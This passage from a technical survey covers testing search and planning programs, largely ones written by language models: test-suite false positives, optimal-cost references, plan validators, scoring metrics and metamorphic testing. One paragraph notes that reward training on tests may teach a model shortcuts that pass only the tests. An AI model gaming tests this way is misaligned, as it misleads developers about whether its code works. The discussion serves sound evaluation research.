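Retrying cannot raise the overall success rate above 50%, and an accepted program is no more likely to be correct after ten attempts than after one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested the same prediction on language models that judge each other's answers, using 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem. As expected, the formula's limit predicted the improvement better at ten attempts than at three.

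Sampling new programs is different from checking one program more thoroughly. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) makes this distinction for checks that involve chance, where repeating the check independently on the same answer can make the verdict more reliable. For search code, rerunning fixed tests usually adds nothing, but running the same program on new random instances can lower b.

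The table assumes a single task. When a model works on many tasks of varying difficulty, allowing more attempts can lower the share of accepted programs that are correct. If b is 0.05 for every task, 95% of passing programs are correct on an easy task with p = 0.5, but only 17% are on a hard task with p = 0.01. A single attempt at the hard task rarely produces an accepted program, while a hundred attempts will almost certainly produce at least one.

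*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) observed this pattern with human-written unit tests. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false positives became more common among the harder tasks that remained. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a related result for mathematical answers. If the checker accepts wrong answers at a fixed rate, an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong on tasks where the model needed more attempts to get one. The number of attempts is therefore worth recording along with the pass.

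### Training a model on the same tests

Training can use test results as a reward, so that the model becomes more likely to write programs that pass. In the simplest case, training makes every passing program more likely by the same factor and removes the failing ones. With the numbers above, half of the model's new programs are correct and half are wrong programs that pass, so p is 0.5, b is 1, and the formula again gives 0.5. The model writes more correct programs than before, but a passing program is no more likely to be correct. Because every program now passes, the suite can no longer be used to separate correct programs from wrong ones.

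In real training, a model may learn a general method and produce more correct programs, or it may learn a shortcut that works only on the tests. If both kinds of program pass every test, they receive the same reward. The same problem arises when the model revises its program using the error messages from failed tests.

Better tests can improve training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on programming-contest problems. With the original tests as the reward, 43.5% of its programs passed a stricter suite. Adding generated tests to the reward raised this to 46.9%. The gain is larger than the variation between repeated training runs, but small enough that it might not appear on a different set of evaluation problems.

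### False positives in code benchmarks

General code benchmarks provide the best evidence of how often wrong programs pass real test suites. An early example is EvalPlus (2023), which gave HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, about 80 times as many tests. Many programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones, so the models' scores fell.

Chambon and colleagues added tests to a collection of contest problems with archives of human solutions and measured the effect. For each problem, a model read the description and one correct solution, then wrote a generator for edge cases, small inputs and typical inputs. The researchers ran up to ten human solutions on the generated inputs and accepted a set of 15 inputs only if at least two solutions agreed on every output. They then ran the archived solutions on the original and new tests for a random sample of 257 problems.

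| Measure | Original tests | With generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that pass, average over problems | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Problems where more than 5% of wrong programs pass | 81 | 27 |
| Correct programs that pass, average over problems | 99.99% | 89.98% |

The last row shows that about one in ten programs that the archive listed as correct failed the new tests. Some of these programs were wrong. On one problem, three of them turned out to have bugs, and the new tests also rejected 26 wrong programs that had previously passed. On another, the new inputs were so large that most correct programs ran out of time, and only 12% still passed. These figures describe the suite before the researchers removed unsuitable tests and problems.

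If some correct programs fail, p in the formula must be multiplied by the share of correct programs that pass. For a model with p = 0.2, at the average rates in the table, the stronger suite would raise the share of accepted programs that are correct from about 75% to 91%. This is only a rough illustration, because the rates vary widely between problems and come from programs written by people. But it suggests that the stronger suite is worth having even if it rejects some correct programs, as long as the model can write more.

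The value of b also depends on whose mistakes the suite has to find. In *UniCode* (2025), generated suites of 50 tests rejected 86% of the wrong submissions to 80 problems, while the best method on TC-Bench achieved 63%. The two studies used different problems and methods, but TC-Bench also leaves out easy and repetitive mistakes. Iyengar found that wrong programs from more capable models pass more often on HumanEval+, on MBPP+ (the extended version of another Python collection) and on a set of contest problems. A stronger model may therefore write more correct programs while its remaining mistakes become harder to find, and a false-positive rate measured with an older model could be too low for a newer one.

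*Precise Debugging Benchmark*, which asks models to repair programs containing deliberate bugs, reports a more favourable result. The researchers submitted 216 repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the original solution to the programming site LeetCode, which has its own hidden tests. LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85%. Experts also examined 100 passing repairs and found none that were wrong. The paper concludes that passing the tests is a reliable sign of correctness on its benchmarks.

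That conclusion is reasonable for these tasks. The sample of 216 is small, but the rate is probably below 5% even allowing for chance. LeetCode's tests could miss some faults, though the expert check makes it unlikely that they miss many. If the experts overlooked nothing, the rule for runs without a failure puts an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate, given no errors in 100 repairs.

However, the 1.85% is not comparable with the 2.11% in the table, because Chambon and colleagues give the share of wrong programs that pass, which is b, while *Precise Debugging Benchmark* gives the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on p. Suppose three-quarters of a model's repairs pass and 1.85% of those are wrong. Then b is about 5%. If only 20% of a weaker model's programs were correct and its mistakes were equally easy to find, about 17% of its programs that passed the same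 suite would be wrong.

Debugging also differs from writing a whole program because the model starts with code that is nearly correct, so it has fewer places to introduce a mistake. The benchmark includes a bug only if the existing tests detect it, so a model cannot pass by leaving the program unchanged. The rejected repairs tended to rewrite more of the program than necessary. For ordinary code generation, the same paper cites a false-positive rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems.

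Writing a search program from a description is the less favourable case for a model. The debugging result is more relevant when the model repairs a planner with a known fault and the suite includes an instance that exposes that fault.

### When the tests contain optimal answers

These benchmarks also have exact expected outputs, which many tests of search code lack. If a contest problem asks for the fewest coins that pay 6, the expected output is 2, and a program that prints 3 fails. A suboptimal program can therefore pass only if the suite contains no input on which it gives a suboptimal answer.

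If a suite checks only whether a plan is legal and reaches the goal, wrong programs that always return such plans will always pass. For these programs b is 1, so the formula reduces to P(correct | pass) = p, and passing is no evidence that the program returns optimal plans. The low false-positive rates from code benchmarks should not be applied to such a suite.

The quality of the oracle can matter a great deal even in ordinary code. *ProgramBench* (2026) measured what share of generated tests a trivially wrong program could pass. The average was 18.5% without quality control on the tests. It fell to 3.7% when a tool flagged weak checks, such as looking only at whether the program reported an error, and the model revised them.

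Adding optimal costs to a planning suite makes the choice of instances important again, because the developer has to compute those costs and may be able to do so only for smaller instances. The 3/n bound then applies only to instances of that size, and a program that returns suboptimal plans on larger ones can still pass.

Planning tests also need to compare outputs differently from most contest tests. Luo and colleagues left out problems with several valid answers, and the method of Chambon and colleagues relies on human solutions producing identical outputs. But a planning instance often has several optimal plans. For example, a target of 10 can be reached as 4+3+3 or 3+4+3, and a test that accepts only one of these will reject correct programs that return the other. Comparing plan costs, as SearchBench does, is safer.

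The developer can test this oracle too. Xie and colleagues made negative test cases for *VeriContest* by pairing valid inputs with wrong outputs, which they took from faulty programs or made by altering correct answers. A complete specification should reject every such pair. The cases exposed 60 specifications that accepted wrong answers, including one for searching a sorted list that allowed negative positions such as −9. For a coin planner, a good negative case is target 6 with the payment 4+1+1. An oracle that accepts it is not checking optimality.

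## Computing optimal costs and scoring answers against them

To decide whether a plan is optimal, a test needs the optimal cost of the instance. It also needs a plan validator, because a plan's cost is irrelevant if the plan breaks a rule. Validators are fast even on long plans, but computing the optimal cost is difficult, and for many large instances no planner can do it in a reasonable time.

### Checking legality before cost

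Write C for the cost of a plan and C* for the optimal cost of its instance. The check has two steps.

1. A validator replays the plan and rejects it if it is illegal or misses the goal. Otherwise it adds up the action costs to get C.
2. The test compares C with C*. The plan is optimal if they are equal and suboptimal if C is larger.

VAL, the usual validator for PDDL, reads the rules of the domain, the start and goal of the instance, and the plan. If it rejects the plan because of an illegal action, it also names the first such action. For the coins, the whole check takes a few lines:

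```
def check(target, plan, optimum):
    left = target
    for coin in plan:
        if coin not in (1, 3, 4) or coin > left:
            return "illegal action"
        left -= coin
    if left > 0:
        return "goal not reached"
    if len(plan) < optimum:
        return "reference cost is wrong"
    return "optimal" if len(plan) == optimum else "suboptimal"
```

No valid plan can cost less than the true optimum, so the result "reference cost is wrong" indicates a mistake in the test itself.

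Papers define "valid" differently. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) calls a plan valid if it breaks no rule. SearchBench calls such a plan feasible. *Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) also requires a valid plan to reach the goal, as VAL does. Below, "valid" has this stricter meaning.

If a test compared costs without validating the plan, it would accept many illegal plans, because breaking a rule often saves actions. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, had Gemini 3 Pro write plans directly, without code. The instances came from Blocksworld, and the model also received them in disguise, as puzzles about moving nodes in a graph. On one set of 33 graph puzzles, its plans fall into three groups:

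| Plan | Number of instances |
|---|---|
| Valid, with the optimal number of actions | 14 |
| Invalid, with the same number of actions as an optimal plan | 12 |
| Invalid, with fewer actions than an optimal plan | 7 |

A test that checked only whether a plan was no longer than an optimal one would have accepted all 33 invalid plans. On one instance, the invalid plan had 230 actions, while an optimal plan has 252.

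In an example from *LexiCon*, an agent must reach a red ball, which takes four actions if it can unlock a green door. The instance adds three rules: the green door must stay locked, the agent must visit a certain room, and a box must later be in another room. With these rules, the optimal plan has 14 actions, so a four-action plan that ignores them appears to beat the optimum by ten actions.

The second step compares costs because an instance can have many optimal plans. In the smallest of Bohnet and colleagues' 33 instances, the goal is to put one block on top of another. Seven blocks cover the first and three cover the second. Removing each of these ten blocks takes two actions, and moving the first block onto the second takes two more, for a total of 22. The robot arm can switch between the two towers at any point, so there are 120 optimal plans even if it puts every removed block on the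 table.

The validator must also use the task's real action costs. *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) gives Blocksworld actions different costs, such as 1 for picking up a block and 3 for stacking one. Two of its example plans have six actions each but cost 14 and 11, so a validator that counted actions would rate them equally.

### Ways to obtain the optimal cost

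The most general method is to run a planner that guarantees optimal plans. Fast Downward, a widely used planning system, does this when it runs A* with an admissible heuristic. Kumar and Cohen used it with a heuristic called LM-cut, which finds sets of actions such that every plan must use at least one from each set. LM-cut adds up the lowest action cost in each set without counting any cost twice, so the sum never exceeds the true remaining cost.

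For simple grids, where a state is just a position, breadth-first search was enough to compute the optimal cost. With Kumar and Cohen's method of adding corrected examples to the prompt, DeepSeek V3 reached the goal on 89 of 100 such instances, and 77 of those plans were optimal. The other 12 were valid but suboptimal, so a validator alone would have accepted them too.

Some planners, such as K*, return several plans in order of cost. Kang used K* in NL2Flow, a system that generates problems about calling software services in the right order. NL2Flow marks a valid plan as suboptimal if it is longer than the shortest plan from K*. On the solvable problems, the best model wrote valid plans 86% of the time and optimal ones 69%.

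One optimal plan is enough for that comparison, but the full set can also show where a plan first becomes suboptimal. Kumar and Cohen ran K* from individual states to find every action that begins an optimal plan. For the coins and target 6, the only optimal first action is to hand over a 3, so the greedy program's mistake is its first action.

For some families of instances, a person can derive the optimal cost as a formula. Bohnet and colleagues generated Blocksworld instances in which each tower contains at most one goal block, and the goal is to stack the goal blocks on top of one another. If there are k goal blocks and d(b) blocks cover goal block b, the optimal cost is

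C* = 2 × (sum of all d(b)) + 2(k − 1).

Every covering block and every goal block except the bottom one has to move at least once, and each move takes two actions. A plan that clears each goal block and then builds the new tower uses exactly that many actions, so the formula gives the optimal cost. It takes almost no time to compute, even for instances whose optimal plans have over 1,000 actions. A* with LM-cut finished within 60 seconds on only one of the listed instances, the smallest in a set with a single goal block. But the formula applies only to this family. Bohnet and colleagues need a different one when two goal blocks share a tower, and they leave arbitrary goals to future work.

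A generator can also compute the optimal cost while it creates the instance. *LexiCon* does this in four steps.

1. It samples an ordinary problem and finds an optimal plan with SymK, another optimal planner.
2. It examines the states that this plan passes through and adds rules that make the problem more expensive to solve, such as keeping the green door locked.
3. It translates the result into an equivalent problem without such rules, because no existing planner supports both these rules and some of the actions.
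4. It runs SymK again and stores the new optimal cost with the instance.

These instances help test search code because a program that omits one of the rules may return the old, lower-cost plan, which the validator then rejects. Adding more rules can also make the instances much harder. In Blocksworld, OpenAI's o3 found optimal plans for 76% of the instances with one rule, 10% of those with seven and none of those with ten.

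The checker in *LexiCon* replaces any action it does not recognise with the legal action whose name is spelled most similarly. This is reasonable when a model writes plans as text, but not when testing a program. The names `room_1` and `room_2` differ by one character, so the correction could turn a faulty output into a valid plan.

Finally, a developer can write a fast solver for one problem type, as SearchBench's creators did for each of their puzzles.

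### Best-known costs and lower bounds

Sometimes none of these methods works. Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (*GenePlan*, 2026) gave A* with LM-cut 30 minutes per instance, but it solved no instances in three of the eight domains. They therefore compared each plan with the lowest-cost plan that any method in the study had found.

Let B be this best-known cost. C* is at most B because a real plan has cost B. A lower bound L is a number that C* cannot fall below. The value of an admissible heuristic at the start state is one such bound. An A* run that has hit its time limit often gives a better one, the smallest f among its open states, because some open state always has an f of at most C*.

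With L = 90 and B = 100, a test can draw these conclusions from a valid plan:

| Cost of the plan | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 104 | Suboptimal, because a plan of cost 100 exists |
| 100 | Unknown, but at most 11% above the optimum |
| 95 | Unknown, but at most 6% above the optimum, and the new best-known cost |
| 90 | Optimal |

In the coin problem, the target divided by 4 and rounded up is a lower bound on the number of coins. For target 10 the bound is 3, so 4+3+3 is optimal and no search is needed. For target 2 the bound is 1 but the optimum is 2, so the bound cannot confirm that 1+1 is optimal.

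The validator can easily verify a best-known cost by replaying the plan behind it, but trusting a lower bound requires trusting the solver that produced it, unless the solver also supplies a certificate that another program can check.

### When the reference cost misleads

Time limits tend to remove difficult instances from the test suite. Kumar and Cohen gave Fast Downward 60 seconds per instance. If it did not finish, they left the instance out of the optimality figures but still checked whether the model's plan was valid. This is a sensible way to treat missing data, but it leaves only instances that an optimal planner can solve quickly. In Kang's dataset, no optimal plan has more than eight steps. Seipp and Segovia-Aguas (2023) report in *IPC 2023* that LM-cut can solve many of the easy instances from that year's planning competition for learning systems, which also had medium and hard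 instances.

Suppose a suite has 100 instances, the optimal planner solves 60 of them, and the program under test is optimal on 57 of those. Reporting an optimal rate of 95% would leave out the 40 instances whose optimal costs are unknown. The rate for the whole suite is between 57% and 97%. If the program makes more mistakes on large instances, as search programs often do, the true rate is below 95%.

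A reference solver may also contain the same misreading of the rules as the program. Suppose the cashier may use at most one coin worth 3, and a language model overlooks this when it writes both the program and the reference solver. For target 6, both return 3+3 and the costs agree, although the real optimum is 4+1+1. A validator written from the real rules would reject 3+3. Kumar and Cohen use a separate check of this kind, as do *LexiCon* and *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025). The latter runs VAL on the benchmark's own PDDL files even when the model has written its own version.

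The opposite misreading is harder to catch. If the real task has no limit on 3s but the model writes one into both the program and the reference solver, both return 4+1+1. The validator accepts this plan because it is legal, as with an incomplete successor function, and the test passes because the two costs agree.

Benchmarks can have a similar weakness when their checks of validity and optimality rely on the same translation of the problem. Kang could not use VAL because it did not support some of the PDDL features in NL2Flow's problems. NL2Flow instead checks validity by adding the plan's actions to the problem as requirements and running a planner on the result. Both of its checks therefore depend on the same translation into PDDL. In *LexiCon*, the validator and SymK both use the problem as translated in step 3, so a mistake in that translation could affect both.

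Solvers can have bugs too. Under the *Evaluation schema* for the 2008 International Planning Competition (IPC), a planner that was supposed to be optimal lost all its points in a domain if it returned one suboptimal plan there, although the organisers tried to give its developers a chance to fix the bug. In the 2023 learning track, IPC disqualified an entry if it returned invalid plans, or suboptimal ones under the optimal metric, in more than one domain. IPC (2023) reported that some planners in that year's classical tracks still had bugs after several rounds of testing.

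A bug in the reference solver can make the reference cost too low or too high. If the cost is too low, the test rejects correct programs, which a developer will probably notice. Validating the solver's own plan prevents this error. If the cost is too high, a program that returns equally costly plans will pass, and the error shows up only when some program finds a cheaper valid plan.

The best protection is to solve the same instances with a second, independent solver. If the two costs differ and both plans are valid, the solver with the higher-cost plan is wrong. Both solvers could also make the same mistake and agree, so they should share as little code as possible and ideally be written by different people. The second solver can be slow. Uniform-cost search is a good choice for small instances because it has no heuristic that could overestimate. The organisers of the 2008 competition planned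 to obtain optimal costs mainly from domain-specific solvers, which could expose errors in the general planners.

Formulas need the same checks. LAMA, which does not guarantee optimal plans, found plans that matched Bohnet and colleagues' formula on the six smallest of the 33 instances. This shows that the formula's value is not too low there, and the argument about covering blocks shows that it is not too high. For the set with a single goal block, however, the printed formula always gives an even number, but every optimal cost listed in the results is odd. On the smallest of these instances, LAMA and A* with LM-cut both found five-action plans, matching the listed cost. The listed costs are therefore probably right, and the printed formula seems to omit one action, perhaps lifting the goal block itself. A developer who used the printed formula for these instances would mark every optimal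 plan as suboptimal.

Even a validator can be wrong. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) points out that VAL's C++ code for plans with timed actions is hard to inspect, although validators are supposed to be simpler than planners. The paper presents a validator and a machine-checked proof that it follows a short formal definition of the rules. Proving a planner correct usually makes it slower. The verified program in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) is about ten times slower than Madagascar, a conventional planner. The verified program also looks for a plan with few steps, but a step can contain several actions, so the plan may not have the fewest actions.

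### Turning costs into scores

Four scores are common, and they treat failures differently.

- The optimal rate is the share of instances with a valid plan of cost C*.
- The relative gap is (C − C*)/C*. It is 0 for an optimal plan and 0.5 for a plan that costs 50% too much. An instance without a valid plan has no gap.
- The competition score is C*/C. It is 1 for an optimal plan, 0.5 for a plan at twice the optimal cost and 0 if there is no valid plan.
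- Success within a budget is the share of instances with a valid plan that costs no more than a set amount, such as C* + 1.

Here are the scores of three faulty coin programs on targets 1 to 10:

| Program | Valid plans | Optimal rate | Mean gap of valid plans | Mean competition score | Success within C* + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 80% | 8.3% | 0.94 | 100% |
| Optimal search without the 4 | 100% | 50% | 33.3% | 0.81 | 90% |
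| Optimal search without the 1 | 70% | 70% | 0% | 0.70 | 70% |

The program without the 1 has the best mean gap but the worst competition score. It finds no payment for 1, 2 or 5, and the mean gap excludes those targets. Reports should therefore always give a gap with the share of instances it covers.

In one extreme case from Zhang and Liu's results, DeepSeek-R1 solved only 2% of the instances whose shortest plans have six actions when the budget equalled the optimal cost. Its optimality score was still a perfect 1.00, because the score covers only solved instances and any valid plan within that budget is optimal. The model solved 38% with a somewhat larger budget and 84% with no budget limit.

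Zhang and Liu told the models the budget, so each of those figures comes from a separate run. A program that doesn't take a budget needs only one run, and the developer can then count how many plans fall within 0%, 5% or 20% of the optimum. If the program accepts a budget and costs are whole numbers, two tests per instance are especially useful. The program should find a plan with a budget of C* and report that none exists with a budget of C* − 1.

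A very bad plan also affects the mean gap much more than the mean competition score. If a program is optimal on 99 instances and returns a plan at ten times the optimal cost on one more, its mean gap is 9%, but its mean competition score is 0.991. Neither ratio works when C* is 0, as in the coloured-ball test where the balls start out sorted. For such instances, the test should require an empty plan.

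### GenePlan's average score

GenePlan uses GPT-4o to write Python programs meant to produce short plans for a whole domain. The model receives several earlier programs with their scores and error messages, and combines and changes them to write a new one. A validator checks the new program's plans on five to ten training instances. The program's score is its average plan length, with a large penalty for every instance it fails to solve. After each generation, the system keeps the ten best programs.

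Murray and colleagues tested the final programs on 30 new instances in each of eight domains. They used the competition score, with the best-known cost in place of C*. GenePlan averaged 0.91, and LAMA with a 30-minute limit averaged 0.93. The difference was not significant in a statistical test on the methods' rankings, but their scores differed much more in individual domains.

| Domain | GenePlan score | LAMA score | Solved by LAMA | Solved by A* with LM-cut |
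|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavypack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Hiking | 0.89 | 0.89 | 100% | 100% |
| Manyferry | 0.95 | 0.95 | 100% | 57% |
| Manygripper | 0.90 | 0.96 | 100% | 27% |
| Manymiconic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 100% | 53% |
| Research | 0.71 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Trading | 0.92 | 0.93 | 93% | 0% |
| Trapnewspapers | 0.94 | 0.70 | 87% | 0% |

GenePlan did much worse than LAMA in the research domain, where researchers read papers and run experiments, and much better in trapnewspapers, a newspaper delivery problem. These differences nearly cancel out in the average.

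Similar scores can also have different causes. In the trading domain, LAMA solved 28 of the 30 instances, nearly always with the best known plan, so it lost points almost entirely on the two it didn't solve. GenePlan solved all 30, but its plans were typically somewhat longer than the best known. Every plan that A* with LM-cut found was optimal, but it ran out of time so often that it averaged 0.42 over the eight domains.

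In some domains, the scores do little to distinguish the methods. Every method that solved the heavypack instances scored 1.00, including those that made no attempt to shorten plans, so plan length probably varies little there. Scores also depend on which methods are included, because the reference is the best plan in the study and adding a better method lowers the other methods' scores. In trapnewspapers, the best plans came from a variant of GenePlan that gave the model a plain-language summary of the domain. Without that variant in the comparison, GenePlan's score of 0.94 might have been higher.

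The hiking result is the most relevant to unit testing. GenePlan's program reached the optimal average plan length on the training instances in the first generation. It scored 0.89 on the test instances, where the true optimum was known because the optimal planner solved every case. A developer who compared costs only on the training instances would have missed the suboptimal plans.

### When any valid plan is enough

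Many tasks do not require a minimum-cost plan. *ProtoReasoning* (2025), which trains language models on planning problems, accepts any plan that passes VAL in its ordinary planning tasks. It computes a reference cost with Fast Downward only when a task requires a plan of minimum or maximum cost.

This approach is right if the task has no cost requirement, since a stricter test would reject programs that do what the user asked. It also allows much larger test instances. In Murray and colleagues' experiments, LAMA solved 97.5% of the instances within 30 minutes, while the optimal planner solved 42%. If every test needed a proven optimum, the developer would have to discard more than half of the suite, including three whole domains.

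However, users who ask for "a plan" rarely want one that costs a hundred times more than necessary, as some plans from the model-written delivery policies did. As a compromise, the test could set a cost budget and accept any valid plan that costs at most, for example, 1.5 times the best-known cost. This rules out very wasteful plans without requiring an optimal planner. If the user needs the cheapest plan, the task description should specify this, and the tests should compare costs with a proven optimum where one is available.

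## Detecting costly plans when the optimal cost is unknown

If no planner can compute the optimal cost of an instance, a developer can still use metamorphic testing, which compares a program's answers with each other. The developer runs the program on the original instance and on a version changed in a known way, then checks whether the two answers satisfy a relation that must hold if both are correct.

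The greedy coin program pays target 3 with one coin and target 6 with three. But using a 3 coin towards target 6 leaves 3, which the program pays with one coin. Target 6 therefore needs at most two coins, so the program's answer of three is suboptimal. The developer can work this out without knowing the optimal cost.

### Relations that optimal costs satisfy

Adding an action cannot raise the optimal cost, because every old plan is still available at the same cost. For the same reason, removing an action cannot lower it. The greedy program breaks this relation on target 6. It uses three coins when the denominations are 1, 3 and 4, but only two (3+3) if the developer removes the 4.

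Multiplying every action cost by the same positive number k multiplies the cost of every plan by k, so the optimal cost is multiplied by k. Checking for this relation does not expose the greedy program, which satisfies it, but does expose some faulty heuristics. In graph 1 from the discussion of coding errors, the route through A costs 2 and the direct action costs 3. A heuristic of 5 at A makes A* return the direct plan. If the developer multiplies the costs by 10 and leaves the heuristic unchanged, A has f = 10 + 5 = 15 and the direct route has f = 30. A* now expands A first and returns a plan of cost 20. Since 20 is not 10 × 3, at least one of the two plans is suboptimal.

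The coin argument above uses a relation between a state and its successor. Write C*(s) for the optimal cost from state s. If action a leads from s to s′ at cost c(a), then

C*(s) ≤ c(a) + C*(s′),

because taking a and then following an optimal plan from s′ is one way to reach the goal from s. Call this the transition relation. For the coins, C*(6) ≤ 1 + C*(3).

When one of these relations fails, the developer also gets a cheaper plan, which is 3+3 in the coin example and the route through A in graph 1. A validator can replay that plan on the original instance, so there is no risk of a false alarm. As with any cost comparison, the validator should check both of the program's plans first.

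The changed instance must be one that the program is supposed to handle. For example, the amount left divided by 4, rounded up, is an admissible heuristic for coins of 1, 3 and 4, but it can overestimate the number of coins needed if the developer adds a coin worth 6. A costlier answer on the new instance would then not be evidence of a fault on the old one. Removing actions or raising their costs is safer, because the true remaining cost cannot fall, so an admissible heuristic stays admissible.

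### When the transition relation proves optimality

If the transition relation holds everywhere, and the program meets two simpler conditions, all its answers are optimal. Let v(s) be the cost the program reports from state s, or infinity if it finds no plan. Suppose that the following holds for the start state and every state reachable from it:

1. If v(s) is finite, it is the cost of a real plan from s.
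2. If s is a goal state, v(s) = 0.
3. For every action a that leads from s to some s′, v(s) ≤ c(a) + v(s′).

Then v(s) = C*(s) in all these states.

To prove this, take any plan from s. Let its actions be a₁, …, aₙ, and let them lead through the states s₁, …, sₙ, where sₙ is a goal. Applying condition 3 at each step gives

v(s) ≤ c(a₁) + v(s₁) ≤ c(a₁) + c(a₂) + v(s₂) ≤ … ≤ c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ) + v(sₙ).

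The last term is 0 by condition 2, so v(s) is at most the cost of this plan. This is true of every plan, so v(s) ≤ C*(s). By condition 1, v(s) ≥ C*(s), because no real plan costs less than the optimum. Therefore v(s) = C*(s). If there is no plan from s, v(s) must be infinite by condition 1, which is also correct.

The first half of this proof applies the earlier argument, that a consistent heuristic with value 0 at the goals is admissible, to the program's own answers.

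All three conditions are necessary. A program that reports 0 for every state satisfies conditions 2 and 3 but breaks condition 1, because it has no plans to support its answers. GPT-4's coloured-ball program breaks condition 2 when it moves balls that are already sorted. The greedy coin program breaks condition 3.

Coin targets from 1 to 10 give 25 transitions to check. The greedy program fails on two of them, from 6 to 3 and from 10 to 7. A program that passed all 25 and met the other two conditions would be optimal for those ten targets, though not necessarily for target 11.

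For most planning problems, developers can check only some of the transitions, because checking all of them would mean running the program from every reachable state. Where a full check is possible, a simple search could usually compute all the optimal costs directly.

### What a partial check can miss

A suboptimal answer can satisfy the transition relation if the answers it is compared with are also too high. Take the search program that omits the coin worth 3. It pays 6 as 4+1+1, and a developer who knows the real rules checks all three transitions from 6:

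| Coin handed over | Amount left | Program's answer for that amount | Upper limit for target 6 | Program's answer for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The program passes all three checks, although two coins are enough. Its answer for 3 is also wrong, and the relation fails only on the transition from 3 to 0. By the proof above, if an answer is suboptimal, the relation fails somewhere along every optimal plan, but the developer doesn't know which states those plans pass through.

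Random sampling can also miss the failing transitions. If a developer checks 5 of the greedy program's 25 transitions at random, the chance of missing both failures is 63%.

A program that implements the wrong rules can still satisfy every relation on every transition tested. Suppose the developer's own list of legal moves also omits the 3 coin. The test then never checks the transition from 3 to 0, and all its other checks pass. The program's answers are optimal, but for a problem with only two kinds of coin. The checks can also pass when the user wants the lowest total tax but both the program and the test count coins.

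Some relations cannot reveal such a misreading even if the developer knows the real rules. A program that ignores 3s in its input gives the same answers before and after someone adds a 3 to the list of coins. This satisfies the relation, which requires only that the optimal cost not rise. The scaling relation also holds, since it is true of any planning problem, including the misread one. The transition relation is more useful here, as long as the transitions and costs come from an independent reading of the task.

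### Tests of planners written by people

*Mutation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning* (Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to general-purpose planners with a tool called MorphinPlan.

1. It runs the planner on an instance and records the cost of the plan.
2. It explores part of the state space from the start state and selects some of the states it finds.
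3. It makes each selected state the start of a new instance and runs the planner again.
4. It checks a relation between the costs of the new plans and the cost of the original one.

The transition relation also applies when the optimal cost is unknown. If reaching a selected state costs 4 and the planner's plan from there costs 7, the original plan should cost at most 11.

MorphinPlan looks for states that expose mutants, the deliberately faulty copies of a program described earlier. In the experiments, this strategy detected more mutants than three alternatives, including random state selection and random walks. The tool also found suboptimal plans from existing planners. The code repository, QuentinMaz's *Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planners (MorphinPlan)*, has scripts for testing mutated planners, two online planning services and Fast Downward. People wrote the original planners,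 so the results do not show how well the method finds the mistakes that language models make.

MAPFFuzz, a tool presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026, tests programs for multi-agent path finding, where many agents must reach their destinations without colliding. It changes the map and the agents' positions together, confirms that the new instance is solvable, and uses metamorphic relations to judge the solutions. In tests with 100 agents on maps of 128 × 128 squares, it found more than 400 cases for each of four solvers (PIBT, HCA, PIBT+ and LaCAM*) in which the solution was over 25% worse than necessary. It also found 37 instances that LaCAM* could not solve even with 30 seconds of parallel computation.

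Human researchers developed these solvers. Some of the solvers, such as PIBT, give up optimality for speed, so a suboptimal solution does not necessarily indicate a coding error. The cases still help someone decide whether a solver is good enough.

### Tests of learned policies

Several studies have tested neural network policies trained for the task, whereas the policies discussed earlier were code written by language models. The relations these studies use still apply to any program that returns plans.

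*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) compares a state with an easier version of it. If a policy succeeds in the harder state but fails in the easier one, the failure was avoidable. The same reasoning works for costs. If t is at least as easy as s, then their optimal costs satisfy C*(t) ≤ C*(s), so a plan from t that costs more than the program's plan from s must be suboptimal.

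They tested policies for three games. In Highway, where a car must avoid traffic, they made states easier by removing a car ahead. In the others, they lowered the ground under a lunar lander and smoothed the terrain for a walking robot. They also did the reverse, making a state harder and checking whether the policy then did better.

The exact answer could be computed for Highway. Over eight runs, the method found an average of 553.2 states where the policy crashed more often than necessary, about 94% of the 588.7 that a perfect oracle found, although Highway is a simple game. In the lunar lander game, at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a fault would have produced many false alarms.

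Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, extended this idea to plan costs and automated it. From a formal description of the problem, their system computes a function D such that

D(s, t) ≤ C*(s) − C*(t).

If D(s, t) is 3, the optimal cost from t is at least 3 lower than from s. If it is −2, the optimal cost from t may be higher than from s, but by at most 2. The policy's plan from t is suboptimal whenever v(s) − v(t) < D(s, t), which is equivalent to v(t) > v(s) − D(s, t). Since v(s) ≥ C*(s) and C*(s) − D(s, t) ≥ C*(t), it follows that v(t) > C*(t).

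For example, suppose that removing an obstacle lowers the cost of the policy's plan from 10 to 7, and that going around the obstacle adds at most 2. The original state must then have a plan of cost at most 9. The transition relation is a special case. If an action of cost c leads from t to s, then t is at most c costlier than s, so D(s, t) = −c.

Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues used D in two ways. The simpler method changes one feature of a state and compares the policy's plans for the original and changed states. The other records the lowest known cost for every state seen during testing. A better plan for one state can lower the known cost of many others. Any state where the policy's plan costs more than the recorded value is a fault. They also combined this record with a conventional search for better plans.

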